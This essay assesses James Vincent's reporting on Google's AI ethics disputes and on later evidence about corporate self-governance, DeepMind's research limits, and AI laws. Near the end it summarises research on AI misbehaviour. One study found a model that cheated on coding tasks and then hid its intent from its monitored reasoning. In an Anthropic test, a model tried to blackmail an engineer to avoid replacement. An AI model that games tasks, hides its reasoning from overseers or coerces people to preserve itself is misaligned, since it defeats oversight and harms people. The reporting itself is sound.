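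Vincent's interviewees had two concerns, which he kept separate. One was how Google had treated Gebru and Mitchell, and what this suggested about its commitment to women and minority staff. The other was whether anyone could trust Google's research on the harms of its own products. Deb Raji, a Mozilla Foundation fellow who is close to Gebru, thought the two were connected because managers who undervalue a researcher will also find it easy to dismiss her findings. Raji had given up her plans to work in industry as a result.

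Her example was *Gender Shades*, the 2018 facial recognition study that Gebru co-wrote. Vincent credited it only to Joy Buolamwini. He wrote that it had changed the priorities of large technology companies, and that many people thought this was why Google wanted to silence Gebru. Gebru was working for Microsoft when the study came out, and it criticised Microsoft's software along with other products. A product manager questioned her about it, and then Microsoft's research lab used its homepage to promote the New York Times report of her findings. So a large company had already tolerated embarrassing work by Gebru, but its managers did so by choice, and nothing obliged Google's managers to do the same.

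### Internal review and the missing facts

Vincent drew his evidence on the trustworthiness of Google's research largely from Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Google's standard internal review checked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. In 2020, apparently in June, the company added another round of review for "sensitive topics" and asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting such work. The topics included facial analysis, China, the oil industry, content recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services.

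Vincent reported that a manager had told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone". He left out the manager's next remark, that this "doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges", which makes the instruction less crude. But he also left out how the paper changed, which is much stronger evidence of distortion than the manager's remark. The draft warned that recommendation systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version said they could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

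He then wrote that "another paper" had lost all its references to Google products, though Reuters seems to have been describing the same one. He did not mention a paper whose reviewers, according to a source, asked the authors to soften a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. He also did not say that Reuters had been unable to determine whether Gebru's paper went through the sensitive topics process, so a reader could easily assume that it had.

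Kress-Gazit described her worry about Google's publications as "the truth but not the whole truth". One paper in the Reuters report fits this description. Researchers found that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Google published the finding, but after internal review the researchers removed a passage on how such disclosures might break copyright or European privacy law.

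Google told Vincent that its review drew on ethicists, human rights specialists and other experts, and had improved many papers. Dean had also pointed to more than 200 publications on responsible AI in a year. Neither reply answers Kress-Gazit's objection, because outsiders see only the papers that pass review. Vincent noted that Google had adjusted the process without giving details. Bloomberg reported that same month that Dean, in a February memo, had given lawyers a permanent role in reviewing sensitive research.

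To show that Gebru's paper was not a wild attack, Vincent pointed out that the draft had 128 references, more than six times the average at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. This is good evidence of effort, but it doesn't rebut Dean's complaint that particular research was missing. A survey of earlier work also naturally cites more than a report of a new experiment.

He also quoted a mixed verdict from the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) endorsed most of the paper's content and told people to read it, but he thought the focus on size was a mistake, since a small model trained on bad data can be just as biased. He also thought *Stochastic Parrots* assumed that models should reflect the world as it ought to be, without acknowledging the case for models that reflect how people use language, including slurs. For example, a system that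 has never seen a slur can't recognise one to filter it out.

Vincent summarised both objections fairly, if briefly. But Goldberg was endorsing the final version, which he found "much improved in many ways" over an earlier draft, so his praise is weaker evidence about the draft that Google rejected. Goldberg also overstated his case when he wrote that none of the paper's criticisms was about model size, because Bender and colleagues cited research showing that larger models are more prone than smaller ones to leak personal information from their training data.

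### The researchers who would still take Google's money

Vincent gave substantial space to people who disagreed with the protest. Some researchers told him they would still work with Google and accepted interference as part of working in an industrial lab. An anonymous professor who had taken Google's money saw no coherent principle that allowed academics to accept funding from the Department of Defense but not from Google. Another researcher recalled that Microsoft had abruptly closed a Silicon Valley lab in 2014 and dismissed more than 50 computer scientists.

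The professor has a point about consistency, but the objection to Google's money was partly about independence. A funder's conduct elsewhere matters less to independence than whether it can influence what researchers publish about its products. Many of Vincent's interviewees thought only better public funding would solve the problem. Vincent added that Google had unusual influence because it had so much computing power and data and expected AI to drive its profits. Niekum, however, said much the same criticism applied to other large technology companies.

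In 2019, Vincent had called regulation the only way to ensure accountability. He now ended his argument more tentatively, asking whether the government needed to look more closely at Google's AI tools if the company couldn't be trusted to examine them. Gebru was more specific, telling MIT Technology Review that companies should keep doing ethics research but that researchers needed labour and whistleblower protection, outside oversight and more independent institutions. Legal protection would at least make it harder to dismiss an internal critic.

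### The I/O article

At its I/O developer conference in May 2021, Google presented LaMDA, a large language model for conversation. The next day, Vincent criticised the company for promoting the technology without addressing the dispute over its risks. A product launch is an unlikely place to discuss two former employees, and Google did acknowledge, in a blog post Vincent quoted, that language models can internalise biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information. These were among the main concerns in Gebru's paper.

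Bender's criticism was therefore more useful than the complaint about silence. Google said it had vetted the text used to train LaMDA but gave no details, and she wanted to know what the vetting involved. Without those details, nobody outside Google could judge whether the company had dealt with the problems or only listed them. She also argued that Google had lost relevant expertise by dismissing two of the paper's authors.

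Vincent was less careful about Google's side in May than he had been in April. In April he wrote that Google had fired Gebru, but added in brackets that the company disputed this and said she had resigned. In May he wrote without qualification that Google had fired her. That is a defensible reading, but he should have told readers that Google disputed it. He did not mention her ultimatum in either article, so even the April readers could not assess Google's claim.

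The omission about Mitchell is more serious. In April Vincent wrote that Google had dismissed her "after searching her email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru", which was her own explanation of what she had been doing. He did not report Google's allegation that she had removed confidential documents and colleagues' private data, although Kahn had published it two months before. In May he quoted Bender's remark that Google had fired both women "nominally over the paper", which was wrong about Mitchell, since Google had given a different reason. Readers might well have concluded that this reason was a pretext, but Vincent never told them what it was.

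Vincent wrote in April that Google had answered his questions with "only boilerplate responses". After the I/O presentation, Dean admitted to the technology site CNET that the company had suffered a real "reputational hit", which supports the central claim of Vincent's April article. Dean also said that Google was "not shy of criticism of our own products", as long as critics stuck to facts and gave "appropriate treatment" to its work on the problems. He had rejected Gebru's paper on much the same grounds, and under Google's internal review, its managers would still decide which papers met that condition.

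## Later evidence on whether AI companies can govern themselves

Vincent stopped covering AI for The Verge in December 2023, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from other people. It bears on three claims in his articles: that charters and ethics bodies without binding force do not change what companies do, that companies suppress research that hurts them, and that only law makes them accountable. He argued for the claims about charters and law himself in 2019. The worry about suppressed research came mostly from the academics he interviewed in 2021.

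### Google drops its pledges on weapons and surveillance

Google rewrote its AI Principles on 4 February 2025. The 2018 version listed applications Google "will not design or deploy", including technologies made mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and those used for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The new version contains no list of excluded uses.

The closest thing to a ban in Google's revised AI principles is a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with, among other things, "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google's old list ruled out any technology whose purpose contravened those principles of law and rights, but following them is now a goal for Google's own oversight. Google also kept its rule that benefits should substantially outweigh foreseeable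 risks, and it still judges for itself whether they do.

Google gave several reasons for the change in *Responsible AI*, the blog post announcing it. Google said AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had published frameworks companies could follow. It also described a "global competition" for leadership in AI, which it thought democracies should win, with companies and governments working together on AI that "supports national security". These are reasons to work with the armed forces of democracies, but they don't explain why Google had to drop the surveillance pledge, since a democracy can also break international norms on surveillance.

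Google had said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned, so it never promised to keep the list forever. But it had also called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern" its research and products. EPIC, a privacy group, treated the revision as a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks. The War Department, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, said it would deploy technology from Google and seven other companies on those networks for "lawful operational use". Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that, under Google's agreement, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts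 have said that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards if they stopped the government from doing something lawful.

The weapons clause in the pledge Google deleted might not have blocked this deal. Injuring people is not Gemini's main purpose, and in 2018 Google said it would consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or custom ones. The surveillance clause is harder to reconcile with the agreement, because a use can be lawful in the United States and still violate international norms.

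Other evidence counts against Vincent's claim. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had been among the successful ones. According to records Bloomberg saw, the decision followed an internal ethics review, though this doesn't prove that the review caused it. Google withdrew a year after deleting its weapons pledge, when neither a law nor its own charter plainly required it to, so an internal process may have restrained the company without being binding.

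Staff pressure achieved less than it had in 2018. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the classified deal when news of it leaked, and about a thousand had signed by early May, fewer than the thousands who had opposed Maven. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power.

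Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, resigned after spending two months trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recalls Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab, insisting that Google's principles "haven't changed", although their text had plainly changed. Sam Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She had joined the lab to work on electricity grids and quit in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries.

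Google had reason to fear refusing, because when Anthropic rejected similar terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. That makes Google's decision easier to understand, but the decision also shows that a voluntary pledge does little to restrain a company when a powerful customer wants it dropped.

### Symbolic and powerful ethics bodies

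Vincent could say that ATEAC had no power, but he had no general method for telling a useless ethics body from a useful one. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) tried to provide one in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*. They collected no data and based their test on an older theory of power inside organisations. They define ethics washing by a company's behaviour, not its intentions.

On their account, an ethics office has power if it meets three conditions, each at least to some degree:

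- It helps the company cope with uncertainty, for example by influencing decisions about products whose social effects are hard to predict.
- The company could not easily replace it.
- It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other departments and that closing it would quickly disrupt the company.

An office that fails any of these is "merely symbolic", however thoughtful its members are. To apply the test, they suggest that a journalist or regulator could ask whether the office can refuse a project and has ever done so, whether other departments obey it, and who can dismiss its members. They argue that a company that advertises its ethics office owes the public answers, and that failing to give them is evidence, though not proof, of ethics washing.

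ATEAC clearly fails the test, since Google closed it with no visible effect on its products. Microsoft's Aether committee might do better, because refusing sales is the kind of power the questions are meant to identify, but Microsoft would have to disclose which sales it refused.

Most advisory bodies would fail this standard, because a company can usually carry on without advice. Biddle and colleagues accept that a powerless office might still do some good by prompting researchers to consider harms they would otherwise overlook, which is close to Bryson's defence of ATEAC. They give Vincent a good account of why weak bodies are suspect, but they don't show that such bodies never change conduct.

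Their explanation of where an ethics office gets its power is more useful to him. They think the office becomes indispensable when demands for ethical conduct come from customers, governments or people the company needs to keep. On this view, a good charter isn't enough to make an ethics office strong, because much of its power depends on pressure from outside the office.

Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that in August 2026 Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the department whose head had announced ATEAC. Critics feared that the team would lose access and independence. The move may matter little if DeepMind still needs the team's approval to release a model, but the team has become less central if it now mostly writes policy papers.

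### A board that could bind the company

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier describe how a company could give a board more power without waiting for legislation. They offer several options and say that no single design suits every company. In the strongest version, the board is a separate legal entity, and the company signs a contract to follow its decisions. The company funds the board through a trust several years in advance, so that it can't threaten to cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling. Members can't be removed for their decisions.

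Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, is one working example of company self-governance. It has a trust, a budget of $20 million a year and the power to overrule the company on individual posts. In 2022, the Taser manufacturer Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board. The members' main recourse was to resign, and nine of the eleven did.

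If ATEAC had been a board of this kind, its members could have used binding powers to require changes to Google's draft policy on face recognition, and a contract could have made it harder for Google to close the council after nine days. Schuett and colleagues also recommend that a special committee choose the first members. Such a committee might have foreseen the trouble that James's appointment would cause.

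It would not necessarily have ended the row, though. They suggest that a board should be able to remove a member only for a special reason, such as breaking its code of conduct, and only by a special majority. That rule protects independent members from the company, but it would also have protected James from the petition. Employees already objected to her advising Google, and would presumably have objected more if she could give it orders.

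The proposal's larger weakness, as its authors acknowledge, is that few companies are likely to accept it, because it takes power away from them. Even a company that signed could ignore a ruling and pay damages. If a board can enforce its decisions in court, the company is no longer purely governing itself, because an outside body can compel it to act. The proposal therefore supports Vincent's view that advice alone is too weak, but it also shows that advice can be given force without a statute.

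### Research and criticism that companies hold back

In 2021 people worried that Google was suppressing research, largely because it internally reviewed papers about sensitive topics. Four years later the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The lab had also introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to Fortune (2026).

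Much of this was ordinary commercial secrecy. A company that spends billions on research may not want to hand its methods to rivals, and delaying a paper by six months does not censor its conclusions. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports the more damaging allegation, made by researchers, that the lab held back work showing Google's own models performing worse. They said it also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a wish to hide Google's own faults would not explain. In both cases, managers seem to have considered something other than whether the research was sound.

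Researchers at the firm Zeki thought DeepMind's publication rules might have made the lab less attractive to scientists. Fortune reported Zeki figures showing that a quarter of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months went to Anthropic. The departures coincided with the rules, but that is weak evidence that the rules caused them, since rivals were also offering other things that might tempt people away.

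Employees' contracts are a more direct form of control than paper review. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) described growing frustration in November 2026 among DeepMind staff in London over legal restrictions on what they could say. Most had signed a non-disparagement clause when they joined, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Washington Post's reporting. Dozens had discussed the clause in an internal group, and some compared it to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google, in response, said it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had changed the contracts of new ones. That leaves current staff on the old terms. It is unclear whether Google could enforce the clause against them, but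 it can still deter those who don't want to take the risk.

Companies have, however, published unflattering findings about their own models. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that cheated on programming tasks and often revealed its plan in its written reasoning. When they penalised the model for reasoning that showed an intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and kept cheating, which made its behaviour harder to monitor. OpenAI was not obliged to publish this, so the paper is evidence against the claim that AI companies suppress all unfavourable research.

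Anthropic reported a more alarming result in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which describes how it tested the model before release. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at an invented company and had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often tried to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic concluded that the model sometimes took extremely harmful actions in such situations, a franker conclusion than one would expect from a company launching a product. But Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and a company risks less by admitting to a bad result in an invented setting than to harm done to a real company.

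Disclosures like these show that a company will sometimes publish bad news, but not how much it leaves out. The company also chooses when to publish and whom to tell. Timing matters most when a model harms someone outside the company. If an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a hospital's records, the hospital would need to know at once so that it could check what the agent had reached and fix the weakness it had used. A candid report months later would be useful to researchers but much less useful to the hospital. Company reports also don't address Gebru's complaint, which was about whether researchers could publish conclusions that their managers disliked.

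### What California and the European Union now require

Two laws now cover some of what Vincent wrote about, though neither was a response to his articles.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of the models that take the most computing power to train, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

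This makes the promises that companies write for themselves legally binding. If Google's AI Principles had been such a framework, the company would have had to follow them while they were in effect, but it could still have deleted the pledges on weapons and surveillance as long as it explained why.

SB 53 also includes whistleblower protections, which Gebru had called for after Google dismissed her. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, or use a contract to prevent such reports. These protections would have done little for Gebru herself. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A paper about biased training data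 and energy use would not meet that definition, and the law does not protect disclosures to the press or the public.

If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, that might well fall outside the reporting duty too, since most of the incidents the duty covers involve injury, death or a catastrophic risk. Reportable incidents go to officials in California, although the hospital would want to be told first.

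Industry's main objection to state AI laws is that they create a patchwork of rules for a national technology. President Trump took up this argument in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The argument is about which government should legislate, so it doesn't show that companies can manage without legislation.

The EU AI Act is much broader. It bans some uses of AI and, as Biddle and colleagues note, requires checks on "high risk" systems before they reach the market. Its rules for general-purpose models come close to what Gebru and Bender had asked for. Developers must document where their training data came from, how they looked for bias in it, and how much energy the model is known or estimated to have consumed. The regulator can demand this documentation, but the public gets only a summary of the training data.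 In 2021, Bender wanted to know how Google had vetted the text behind LaMDA. Under the Act, a European official, though not Bender herself, could require an answer about a comparable new model.

Evidence of enforcement is harder to find because the powers are new. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months by December 2026. Enforcement can also be slow, as in the Facebook housing case, which took more than three years to go from charge to settlement. The case for both laws therefore rests mostly on what they require, since there is much less evidence of how they have changed companies' behavior.

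Companies mainly object that the Act will slow the development of AI in Europe. Walker made this argument for Google in July 2025, while announcing that the company would sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the rules. The Commission made a partial concession in November 2025, when it proposed delaying most of the high-risk rules, then due in August 2026, until as late as December 2027. Legislators can weaken their commitments too, but the Commission needed the European Parliament and the member states to agree, whereas Google could rewrite its principles on its own.

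Neither law covers the Pentagon agreement. The EU law excludes systems used solely for military purposes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. This complicates Vincent's argument, because the government is the customer here and wanted fewer limits than a company might have set. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. A contract for "any lawful purpose" restricts the government only as far as the law does, and an anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that on surveillance "we just don't have the laws or the regulations."
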